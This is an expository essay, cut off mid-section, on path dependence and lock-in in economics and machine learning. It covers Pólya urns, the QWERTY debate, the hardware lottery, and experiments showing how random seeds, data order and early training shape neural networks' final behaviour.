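# Path Dependence and Lock-in in Machine Learning, and Whether Human and Model Bias Share a Mechanism

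## What path dependence and lock-in mean

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the history that led to it, and not only on present conditions. Lock-in is a state that later evidence no longer changes, although the same evidence would have changed it earlier. Economists developed both ideas in the 1980s, mainly to explain why industries keep old technical standards. Applied to learning, they raise the question of whether an early accident can permanently determine what a person or machine ends up doing. The accident might be the random numbers from which a neural network starts, or the good luck of the first person hired from some group. When the lasting result is a bias, a further question is whether people and AI models acquire it through the same process or develop similar biases through different ones.

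### Kinds of history dependence

Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that the term had become "a trendy way to say that history matters", and proposed stricter definitions. These treat a process as a series of outcomes, one per period, with a rule that uses the history so far to set the probability of each possible next outcome.

A process is *outcome dependent* if its next result depends on its past results, and *equilibrium dependent* if its long-run behaviour depends on them. When two political parties take turns being listed first on the ballot paper, the process is only outcome dependent. The order in the last election determines the order in this one, but over many elections each party is listed first half the time, whichever began. An example of equilibrium dependence is an urn holding two balls of different colours, from which someone draws one, puts it back and throws the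 other away. Every later draw then gives the same colour as the first. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse, so evidence that past results affected the present one does not show that the long-run behaviour could have been different.

The ergodic theorem, a result from probability theory, makes the long-run claim harder to establish. Suppose a process has a finite number of states, its rules for moving between them never change, and every state can eventually lead to every other. Then it has the same long-run distribution of outcomes wherever it starts. Anyone who claims equilibrium dependence has to say which of these conditions fails. Page adds that a process can have so many states that it would settle too slowly for the theorem to predict anything useful. This is probably the most important exception for a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

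Page also calls a process *path dependent*, in the strict sense, if the order of past events matters, and *phat dependent* (an anagram of "path") if it matters which events happened but not in what order. A juror who only counts how many colleagues have voted guilty is phat dependent, while one who also gives weight to who spoke first is path dependent. Most writers use "path dependence" for both, so the term alone doesn't show whether order mattered.

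*Early path dependence* also differs from *sensitivity to initial conditions*, a term from chaos theory. Sensitivity to initial conditions describes deterministic processes, such as the equations of a weather model, in which a tiny difference at the start grows until the forecasts have nothing in common. In early path dependence, chance events near the beginning change the probabilities of later outcomes without determining them. Page's example is the common law, in which judges give weight to old rulings but still overturn some of them. In other processes, only the recent past affects what happens next. A learner that steadily forgets would be an example.

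### The Pólya urn

The standard model of a self-reinforcing random process is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, you draw a ball at random, return it, and add another of the same colour.

On the first draw, red has a chance of 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of red rises to 2/3. Two histories of three draws can then be compared:

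- red, red, blue: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- red, blue, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

Blue, red, red also has a probability of 1/12. All three histories leave three red balls and two blue ones in the urn, so the chance of red on the fourth draw is 3/5 after each. The order of the earlier draws makes no difference, so the urn is phat dependent.

The urn's long-run composition nevertheless depends on history. In three draws, the chance of three reds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Exactly two reds can occur in three orders, each with a chance of 1/12, so their total chance is also 1/4. By symmetry, one red and no reds have a chance of 1/4 each. For any number of draws, every possible count of reds is equally likely. As the urn fills, the share of red settles within each run, but it may settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Two runs with the same start and the same rule may end near 80 per cent and 37 per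 cent red.

Although the order of the draws adds no information once all of them are known, changing an early draw and letting the rest follow has a larger effect than changing a late one. Rigging the first draw to come up red raises the expected long-run share of red from 1/2 to 2/3. Rigging the tenth draw instead raises it only to about 54 per cent, because the urn already holds eleven balls.

The urn also illustrates lock-in. Adding ten blue balls at the start, when the urn holds one ball of each colour, cuts the share of red from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. Adding them when it holds 500 of each cuts the share to 49.5 per cent. The same arithmetic applies in models of policing where the findings of earlier patrols determine where the next ones go.

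This result requires reinforcement. If we instead add a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, every draw still depends on earlier draws, but the share of red approaches one half in every run. Page calls this the Balancing Process.

### QWERTY and increasing returns

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines a path-dependent sequence of economic changes as one in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. It uses the QWERTY keyboard as its example. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at most of the layout by trial and error after 1867, while trying to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from clashing. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, there could not have been many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States. Rival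 designs without typebars did not need this arrangement, and some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those rivals began to offer QWERTY too.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its inventors had adapted to Remington's keyboard. An office got more out of a machine whose layout typists already knew, and typists did better to learn the layout that most offices had. David calls this technical interrelatedness. It brought economies of scale, since each new QWERTY typist made the whole system cheaper to use. Typists' training was also hard to reverse, whereas makers could rearrange a machine's keys at little cost, so makers adapted their machines to the typists. David compares the process to a generalised Pólya urn with stronger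 reinforcement than the basic version. One colour is certain to take over such an urn eventually, but nobody can predict which.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) turned the idea into a general model, which the economic historian Puffert illustrates with numbers. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. One kind gets a payoff of 10 from technique A and 8 from technique B, and the other kind gets the reverse. Each technique's payoff rises by one point for every ten people who have already adopted it. At first everyone buys according to taste, and market shares fluctuate. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead outweighs the two-point difference in taste, and from then on even buyers who prefer B choose A. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had concluded that small events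 "are not always averaged away".

Arthur also showed how such a market could settle on the worse technique. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains one point for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains three points for every ten. After ninety adoptions each, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But each newcomer compares only the current returns, so everyone chooses A, and B never gets the adoptions that would make it better.

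The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged both the history and the theory. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments as evidence that retraining a typist on August Dvorak's rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed in a 1990 article that the evidence for such a large advantage came from dubious experiments. They also cited ergonomic studies that put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates it at about 10 per cent.

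Their theoretical reply, made in 1995, was that writers on the subject had run together claims of very different strength. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees:

- **First degree.** An early choice has lasting effects, but nothing is lost by it. Someone parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it, yet on the information they had it was no mistake.
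- **Third degree.** A better alternative is both known and attainable, at the time of the choice or later, and people still fail to take it.

Only third-degree path dependence conflicts with the standard economic view that rational agents reach efficient results, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it often occurs. If people can foresee that B will be better, someone can profit by getting them to adopt it. For example, the owner of B could sell below cost to the first buyers and recover the money once B had more users.

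Puffert finds that Liebowitz and Margolis appear to be right that switching keyboards today would cost more than it gains. But he finds that they never answered David's argument that independent typing schools helped QWERTY win. They suggested that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming the standard.

Later research has questioned whether QWERTY arose by accident. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that the layout was about the best solution to a serious but temporary problem that its designers could have reached in 1873 with their resources. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, go further and describe QWERTY as the product of deliberate creative design, tied to an intellectual property strategy. If they are right, chance had less to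 do with the keyboard's origin than David supposed. Even so, the layout was made to suit typebars and is still used on keyboards that don't have them.

Much of this dispute is about whether markets fail, which is a separate question from whether history determined the result. *Path Dependence* (David, 2005) distinguishes path dependence, which is a property of a process, from lock-in to an inefficient outcome, which is one possible consequence. For learners, the second degree of path dependence is the most interesting of the three. A person or program that has seen only a few examples can act sensibly on them and still settle into a habit that fuller information would have ruled out.

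Page objects to the mechanism that Arthur and David had both put at the centre, increasing returns, in which an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Page proves that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium dependence. An urn with four colours shows why they are not necessary. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But each draw adds a ball to the pair it came from, so the two pairs behave exactly like the two colours in the Pólya urn, and the long-run shares again depend on chance.

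Petrol cars show why increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence. A century ago petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them, and electric cars at first outsold petrol ones. But most people lived in rural areas, where petrol could be delivered in cans, while the electricity supply did not extend beyond towns. Page judges that if history were rerun a million times, petrol would win almost every time. Its increasing returns were so much stronger than those of steam and electric cars that early sales made little difference.

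In Page's analysis, exclusion drives path dependence in the keyboard case. If buying a QWERTY machine left the value of every other keyboard unchanged, people would eventually own both kinds and the order of purchases would not matter. The order matters because someone with one typewriter has little use for another, and because each QWERTY buyer makes other layouts less worth learning. Limits on money, space, time or attention have the same effect. They affect learners directly, because a trial used on one option can't be used to learn about the others.

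### The hardware lottery

The closest counterpart to QWERTY among design choices in AI research is the hardware lottery, Hooker's term in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is the neural network. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that the networks require. Progress came in the 2000s, when researchers repurposed graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video games and film. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats; a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four GPUs. Chips specialised for neural networks have since made it harder to depart from the usual designs.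 Capsule networks, an alternative image-recognition design, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised ones. Developing a new chip took two to three years and $30 to $80 million.

The argument now centres on the Transformer, the network design behind most large language models. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the current winner of the hardware lottery because GPUs handle its dense multiplications well, while graph neural networks, a closely related family, train orders of magnitude more slowly on the same machines. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that designing chips and models together could entrench Transformers at the expense of other ways of generating text. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, holds that GPU economics made the Transformer "the path of least resistance", although this would not show that any alternative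 is better. By contrast, *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) finds that in image generation, chips kept adapting to models that researchers had already chosen. The two accounts are compatible if popular models shape the next chips and those chips then favour similar models, much as typists and typewriters reinforced each other. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) still treated hardware that can support new kinds of model without new silicon as a ten-year goal. How much of the Transformer's success is due to the lottery remains unclear because, as Hooker concedes, it is hard to work out how a rejected idea would have done on different machines.

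### How a neural network learns

The counterfactual is much easier to study in a single model, because researchers can train the same network again. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training begins with random weights. The program processes some examples and computes a *loss*, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. *Gradient descent* then calculates which direction of small change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

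The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Repeating a run with the same seed, data and settings gives the same result, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Changing the seed changes the run's early history.

Developers usually train large language models in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns from a vast and varied body of text, mostly by predicting the next piece of it. Pretraining is the early history for the next stage, *fine-tuning*, which is shorter and uses examples that developers have chosen to bring out particular behaviour, such as following instructions.

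A network with only one weight, w, is enough to show how gradient descent can produce both path dependence and lock-in. Let the loss be (w² − 1)². It is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, and between these two valleys there is a hump at 0. The slope of the loss is 4w(w² − 1), so each step of gradient descent is

new w = w − step size × 4w(w² − 1).

With small steps, a run that starts at 0.1 ends at 1, and a run that starts at −0.1 ends at −1. Both solutions fit the data perfectly, and only the starting point determines which one a run reaches. If the loss were (w − 1)², which has a single minimum, every run would end at 1.

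Suppose that new data add a term, w, to the original loss, which favors lower values of the weight. A fresh weight at 0.1 moves left and ends near −1.1. A weight that earlier training has brought to 1 moves only to about 0.84, because the hump blocks it from going further. The new data would have determined the result at the start of training, but now they barely change it. If the new term is twice as strong, 2w, the right-hand valley disappears and the trained weight moves to about −1.2. Lock-in is therefore always relative to some amount of later training.

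Real networks have so many weights that they may have ways around a hump that would block a single weight, so the example is not a prediction of how they will behave.

### Three senses of bias

The word "bias" has three meanings in this field, and arguments about people and models easily slide from one to another.

A *social bias* is unequal treatment or judgement of groups, as when an employer rates the same application lower because of the applicant's name. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure from some norm of reasoning. For example, people who have just seen a high number tend to give higher estimates of an unrelated quantity. An *inductive bias* is a learner's preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Three points in a row fit both a straight line and endless wavy curves, and a learner that picks the line has an inductive bias towards simple shapes. Such a preference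 is not in itself a fault, because no learner could go beyond its examples without one. Seol's example is the convolutional network, an image-processing design that starts with small patches of neighbouring pixels. Because this design favours local patterns, such networks reached good results with far less data than later designs needed.

A bias toward simple rules can lead to a social bias that nobody taught. For example, a learner that prefers simple rules and has met three unreliable people from one town may conclude that people from that town are unreliable. An *inherited bias*, by contrast, is one that a model copies from human text or human decisions. The difference matters when comparing models with people, because a model that repeats a stereotype from its training text is evidence that people held the stereotype, but little evidence of whether the model would have formed it from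 its own experience.

### Two questions for every case

A learner can be path dependent, locked in, or both. It is path dependent if a different early history would have given a different result, and locked in if later experience cannot reverse the result.

Researchers can test for path dependence by repeating a process and leaving everything to chance again, or by deliberately changing something early on. The two tests can give different results. In Arthur's market where everyone chooses the worse technique A, all buyers are alike, so every repetition ends with A. But if someone had paid the first thirty buyers to take B, the next buyer would have found B worth 13 and A worth 10, and the market would have gone to B. Training a model with several seeds is a test by repetition, while changing its early training data is a deliberate change. Even if every seed leads to the same outcome, changing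 the early data might still lead to a different one.

A result can be very persistent without being path dependent if every plausible starting point leads to it. The petrol car is such a case on Page's reading, and so is the weight in the single bowl. A bias may likewise be hard to remove because of the data, the task or the learner's design rather than an early accident, and a different start would then have led to the same bias.

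The second question has to specify how much pressure is applied, since enough pressure will change almost any state. A state is locked in if later experience fails to change it when the same experience would have changed it earlier. Both questions have fairly clear answers for railway gauges. The usual distance between rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from the mining tramway where the engineer George Stephenson gained early experience. His rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for many others, had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that the world's gauges would have developed differently if the rivals had been chosen. Several countries have since converted large parts of their networks. Spain, whose gauge differs from France's, has not done so, and the estimated cost was five billion dollars. Choosing a different gauge before anyone laid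 the track would have cost almost nothing.

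## Training the same network from different starts

The simplest test for path dependence in a neural network is to train it many times and change only the seed. If the starting weights or the data order has a lasting effect, networks with the same design and data should end up measurably different.

### Why the order of updates can matter

Take a network with one weight, w, and two training examples, A and B. Let the loss on A be (w² − 1)² − w and the loss on B be (w² − 1)² + w, so that A favours higher values of w and B favours lower ones. Their average is (w² − 1)², the loss with two valleys from the previous section. With a step size of 0.1, start at w = 0, on top of the hump between the valleys, and take one step on each example:

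- A, then B: w moves to 0.1, then back to about 0.04.
- B, then A: w moves to −0.1, then back to about −0.04.

If training then continues on both examples together, w ends at 1 when A came first and at −1 when B did. The later example cannot fully reverse the earlier one, because by then the slope of the hump is also pushing w away from 0.

Now suppose the two losses are w² − w and w² + w, whose average, w², has a single minimum at 0. Training on A then B ends at w = −0.02, and training on B then A ends at 0.02. The order still affects the result after two steps, but further training on both examples brings w to 0 either way. In Page's terms, both processes are outcome dependent, but only the one with two valleys is equilibrium dependent. Real networks have *non-convex* loss surfaces, which are not shaped like a single bowl, so their early updates could have lasting effects, but only experiments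 can show whether they do.

### Training memory

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, give a formal definition of this kind of dependence. Let θₜ be the weights at step t, bₜ the batch of examples that the program is about to process, Hₜ everything that happened earlier, and Δθₜ the next change in the weights. Training has *memory* at step t if

P(Δθₜ | θₜ, bₜ, Hₜ) ≠ P(Δθₜ | θₜ, bₜ).

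In words, someone who already knows the current weights and batch could still predict the next update better by learning the history.

One reason is that most training programs use more than the current gradient. With *momentum*, for example, each step follows a running average of past gradients. At a common setting of 0.9, the influence of an old gradient halves about every seven steps, and at 0.999 it halves about every 693. The data order is another source of memory. A program that shuffles the data and goes through it once per *epoch* will not repeat an example until the next epoch, so the examples it has already used limit which ones can come next.

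If we count the running averages, the position in the shuffled data and any other stored records as part of the present state, the next update depends only on that state. Whether training has memory therefore depends partly on what we count as the present state, and anyone who claims that it has memory should specify what that state includes.

The definition also covers only the next step. In the two-valley example, each update depends only on w and the current example, yet the order of the first two examples determines where w ends up, because the weight itself stores the history. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis list this effect separately, as parameter-path dependence. It is the more likely source of lock-in, since running averages fade within hundreds or thousands of steps, while a training run may last much longer.

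### The early chaotic phase

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when in training a network's outcome is determined. They made two copies of each partly trained image-recognition network and trained both to the end, with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. They then examined the networks on the straight line between the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂. These networks have weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1.

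The *barrier* is the highest error anywhere on this line minus the average error at its two ends. If it is close to zero, the networks are *linearly mode connected*. Frankle and colleagues allowed up to two percentage points for noise. The same test can be applied to the loss in the one-weight example, where the solutions 1 and −1 both have a loss of 0. The loss halfway between them is 1, so they are not connected. Two runs that both ended at 1 would have no barrier between them.

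When the copies separated at the very start, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. Copies of ResNet-20, a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of tiny photographs, became reliably connected if they separated after 3 per cent of training. For the larger ResNet-50, trained on the much bigger ImageNet collection, this took 20 per cent. Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks, training every copy for the full length after it separated, and found results indistinguishable from the first test.

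In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) described early training as chaotic and found that the first two to three epochs determined a network's final *basin*, a region where the loss stays low along a straight line between any two networks. The networks kept changing after that, but more slowly.

A barrier does not prove that two networks work differently, because reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, changes its weights but not its outputs. Other studies have found curved paths of low loss between networks that have a barrier on the straight line between them.

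In these tests, randomness still affected training after the copies separated. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed that randomness in *The Butterfly Effect* by giving both copies the same batches in the same order, and they made one small change to one copy. Altering a single weight at the start produced a large barrier by the end of training. Changes of the same size made 0.5 per cent of the way through produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced a barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the two copies as closely as possible did not lower the barriers, and the copies also differed in how they represented images internally. Kwok and colleagues therefore think the networks had learned different functions.

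In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar transition with a change of only one ten-millionth in size. For VGG-16, another image network, the transition came at about step 2,500. Earlier changes led to barriers and to different answers on test images, while later changes had far less effect.

These two experiments show sensitivity to initial conditions, and the tests with different data orders show early path dependence. In all of them, the sensitive period is short. After that, the basin a network will reach is fixed, but the experiments tested this only on the same training data. Switching to different data partway through training is a harder test of lock-in, and so is starting with bad data, which can do lasting damage.

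### Which training recipes erase the starting weights

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* whether a network's starting weights still affect its accuracy after training. They varied the *scale* of those weights, the typical size of the random numbers, and defined *initialization memory* as the gap between the best and worst average result across scales. Their main experiment used ResNet-9, a small image network, with 25 scales, ten seeds per scale, and several ways of calculating the updates.

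The gap was largest with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. With a small step size and batches of 128, the networks got more than 99.5 per cent of the training images right at every scale. On new images, accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest, and the widest gap between any two scales was 26.5 points. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs made almost no difference. Under these conditions, the gap was only 4 to 5 points with Adam, AdamW and Muon, three methods that use recent gradients to reshape each step.

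SGD could also erase the effect with the right settings. Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how much training has occurred. For plain SGD, they propose using the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size. A larger batch lowers this total in two ways, because each step counts for less and an epoch contains fewer steps. The table shows how the total changes for runs with the same number of epochs, next to the gaps that Das and colleagues measured.

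| Batch size | Initial step size | Total, relative to the first row | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

The gap shrinks as the total grows, with one small exception. On this measure, going from 300 to 5,000 epochs is only a seventeenfold increase, which helps explain why the extra training had so little effect.

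*Weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, was even more effective. Combined with a step size of 0.01, it cut the gap to 0.3 points. A well-tuned standard recipe, with large steps, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered images, reached 94.2 per cent accuracy with no gap.

Zero initialization memory means that average accuracy does not depend on the scale of the starting weights. It does not mean that the particular numbers drawn have no effect, or that every run finds the same solution. Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 networks had accuracies within about 0.1 points of 91.7 per cent, but runs that separated at the start still ended up in different basins.

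### Reversing the order of tasks

Networks that converge in accuracy but not in weights may still carry traces of their history in their internal representations. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this with 20 pairs of small networks that learned to read handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, while the other did the reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order. Without this last phase, each network would have done best on the digits it had seen most recently.

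In 16 pairs, both networks scored at least 97 per cent and their accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. Mutlu then compared their representations at two layers, using a measure that equals 1 when both networks arrange the same images in the same way relative to one another. The history score is 1 minus the measure's average over the two layers, so a perfect match would score zero. The matched pairs averaged 0.139, and their networks disagreed on about 3 per cent of the test images, which is a lot for networks that make so few errors. After 10,000 shared updates, error rates averaged about 1.4 and 1.5 per cent. Disagreement averaged 2.7 per cent, close to the sum of the two error rates, which suggests that the two networks in a pair mostly made different mistakes.

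The difference remained after more shared training. In five new pairs that continued for 50,000 updates, the average history score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the score was rising, and Mutlu does not claim that it was, but it was clearly not heading towards zero. The effect also appeared when the two early tasks used all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were upright or rotated.

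Part of the explanation may be that some neurons stop learning. The networks used a common type of neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and its weights then get no gradient. Switching to a variant that lets a small gradient through even then lowered the final score in all five pairs, from an average of 0.155 to 0.115, but the drop fell short of conventional statistical significance.

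It is less clear how much the different representations matter. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new output layers on them. The two histories did about equally well with 500 labelled images per digit, but with 50, the networks that had started with digits 0 to 4 scored about 0.6 points higher. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton likewise found that networks trained along two very different paths learned the same features on three simple tasks, but that networks from one path could encode them up to ten times more efficiently. We also can't conclude that task order is special, because a change to one weight can send a network to another basin, so almost any early difference might have a similar lasting effect.

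### Language models from different seeds

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known demonstration that models with similar scores can behave differently. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same pretrained weights, and only the data order and the starting weights of a small added output layer differed. On ordinary test questions, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

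McCoy and colleagues then used pairs of sentences that contain the same words with the roles swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only looks for shared words will answer that it does. On these pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fitted the training data about equally well, and that BERT's inductive bias was too weak to favour one of them consistently. In this case the basins did correspond to behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found the models that used sentence structure in one basin and those that relied on shared words in another.

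Even small differences in ordinary scores can be misleading, because a test has a limited number of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but this would have been an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

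McCoy's runs all shared one pretrained model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated pretraining with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was much the same across seeds, apart from two of the largest models, whose loss had jumped during training. Individual answers were less consistent. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, that would mean giving the same answer about 63 per cent of the time. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

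Agreement was higher early on, at about 0.7. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to each possible next word, and found a related pattern in five of the ten seeds. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context, they moved apart, although all of them were getting better at prediction. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. Predictions varied more for rare words, and for words such as nouns and verbs, than for common grammatical words. This is another reason to expect differences on unusual inputs.

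Models that look alike after pretraining can also differ after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without showing them the coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups. The final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of each other, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. Most of the others had learned to do the task well when all the cities came from the same group.

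In seven of the models that Yang and Park fine-tuned repeatedly, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed. To test whether the internal representation was responsible, they trained two poor models to match a good model's representation before and during fine-tuning. The poor models' accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at 0.07. In the Pythia language models, which van der Wal and colleagues had also used, copying a strong seed's representation raised a weak seed's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40 on questions that combine two facts. This supports the explanation outside the artificial world of cities, but nobody has yet identified which property makes a representation good.

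### Starting weights, data order and rounding

Results differ on which part of the seed matters more, the starting weights or the data order. Yang and Park combined the starting weights of some runs with the data orders of others and found that neither predicted success by itself, so a good result depended on the combination. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that in language models with 160 million weights, data order affects the contribution of different kinds of text somewhat more than starting weights do.

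*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the reverse for image generators, using a standard score of image quality. Varying only the starting weights reproduced 67 per cent of the usual spread in scores between runs, and varying only the data order reproduced 51 per cent. Varying only the random noise that the training method adds at every step reproduced 77 per cent. These sources overlap, so the percentages are not separate shares of a total.

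Even training runs with the same seed can produce different models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of a one-billion-weight model with the same seed. After safety training, the new runs differed from the original in which requests they refused, almost as much as runs with new seeds did. Early training is so sensitive that tiny rounding differences between processors may be enough to cause this. In the image generators, however, rounding did not drive the spread in quality scores.

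How much the seed matters also depends on the network's design. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained networks with 40 seeds on each of several tasks. In modular arithmetic, some runs took thousands of epochs longer than others to learn the general rule, while all 40 runs on a standard image task went through the same stages. Removing two components that make image networks easier to train made the image runs vary too, and adding similar stabilising components made the arithmetic runs more consistent.

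### Average scores and larger models

With a well-tuned recipe, the seed usually has little effect on a network's average test score. It has much more effect on internal representations, individual answers and behaviour in situations the training data did not cover. Average scores vary more mainly when settings are poorly chosen, as in Das and colleagues' low-step SGD runs, or when an occasional run fails, as two did in *PolyPythias*.

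Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and the largest language model in *PolyPythias* has 410 million. Other researchers have pretrained a seven-billion-weight model with ten seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues note that its intermediate versions are not public. The evidence on the effect of scale is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues' larger models agreed with each other more, but the larger BERT varied more between fine-tuning runs than the smaller one. Longer pretraining doesn't guarantee stability either. Kwok and colleagues found that on some language tasks, the BERT models with the most pretraining were the most easily diverted by a small change at the start of fine-tuning.

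## Early experience that later training cannot undo

The networks in the previous section differed mainly by chance, and nearly all of them trained on good data. A learner whose early experience was faulty has something specific to unlearn. Biologists have examined such cases since the 1960s, mostly in studies of young animals' vision.

### Kittens and children with cataracts

The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens and reopened it weeks or months later. *Harnessing brain plasticity to improve binocular vision in amblyopia* recounts that three months of closure could impair a kitten's vision for life. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect on its visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. A *critical period* is an early window in which experience has lasting effects that the same experience would not have later. *Fast Recovery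 of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens following Brief Exposure* puts kittens' peak sensitivity to the closure of one eye at four to five weeks of age, and the end of the critical period somewhere between four and eight months. Researchers have also described critical periods in hearing, birdsong and language.

The closure changes the brain rather than the eye. Afterwards, most cells in the visual cortex respond only to the eye that stayed open. *Retinal and Optic Nerve Integrity Following Monocular Inactivation* attributes this to a weakening of the connections from the closed eye, after which the cells that relay its signals shrink. According to *Dark Rearing Promotes the Recovery of Visual Cortical Responses*, reopening the eye within the critical period can reverse the effect if the closure was brief.

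A cataract, which clouds the lens of the eye, can cause *amblyopia* in a child. Amblyopia is poor vision that comes from the way the visual system developed, and it persists after the eye can form a clear image. Surgeons remove the cataract, and doctors then patch the stronger eye to make the child use the weaker one. Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021), in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*, report that patching largely fails if it begins after the age of ten, or after the first year of life if the child was born with the cataract.

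### Training a network on blurred images

The usual explanation for critical periods is that biochemical changes make the brain's connections harder to alter as it matures. Artificial networks don't undergo these changes, so *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) simulated a cataract in one to test whether it would still have a critical period.

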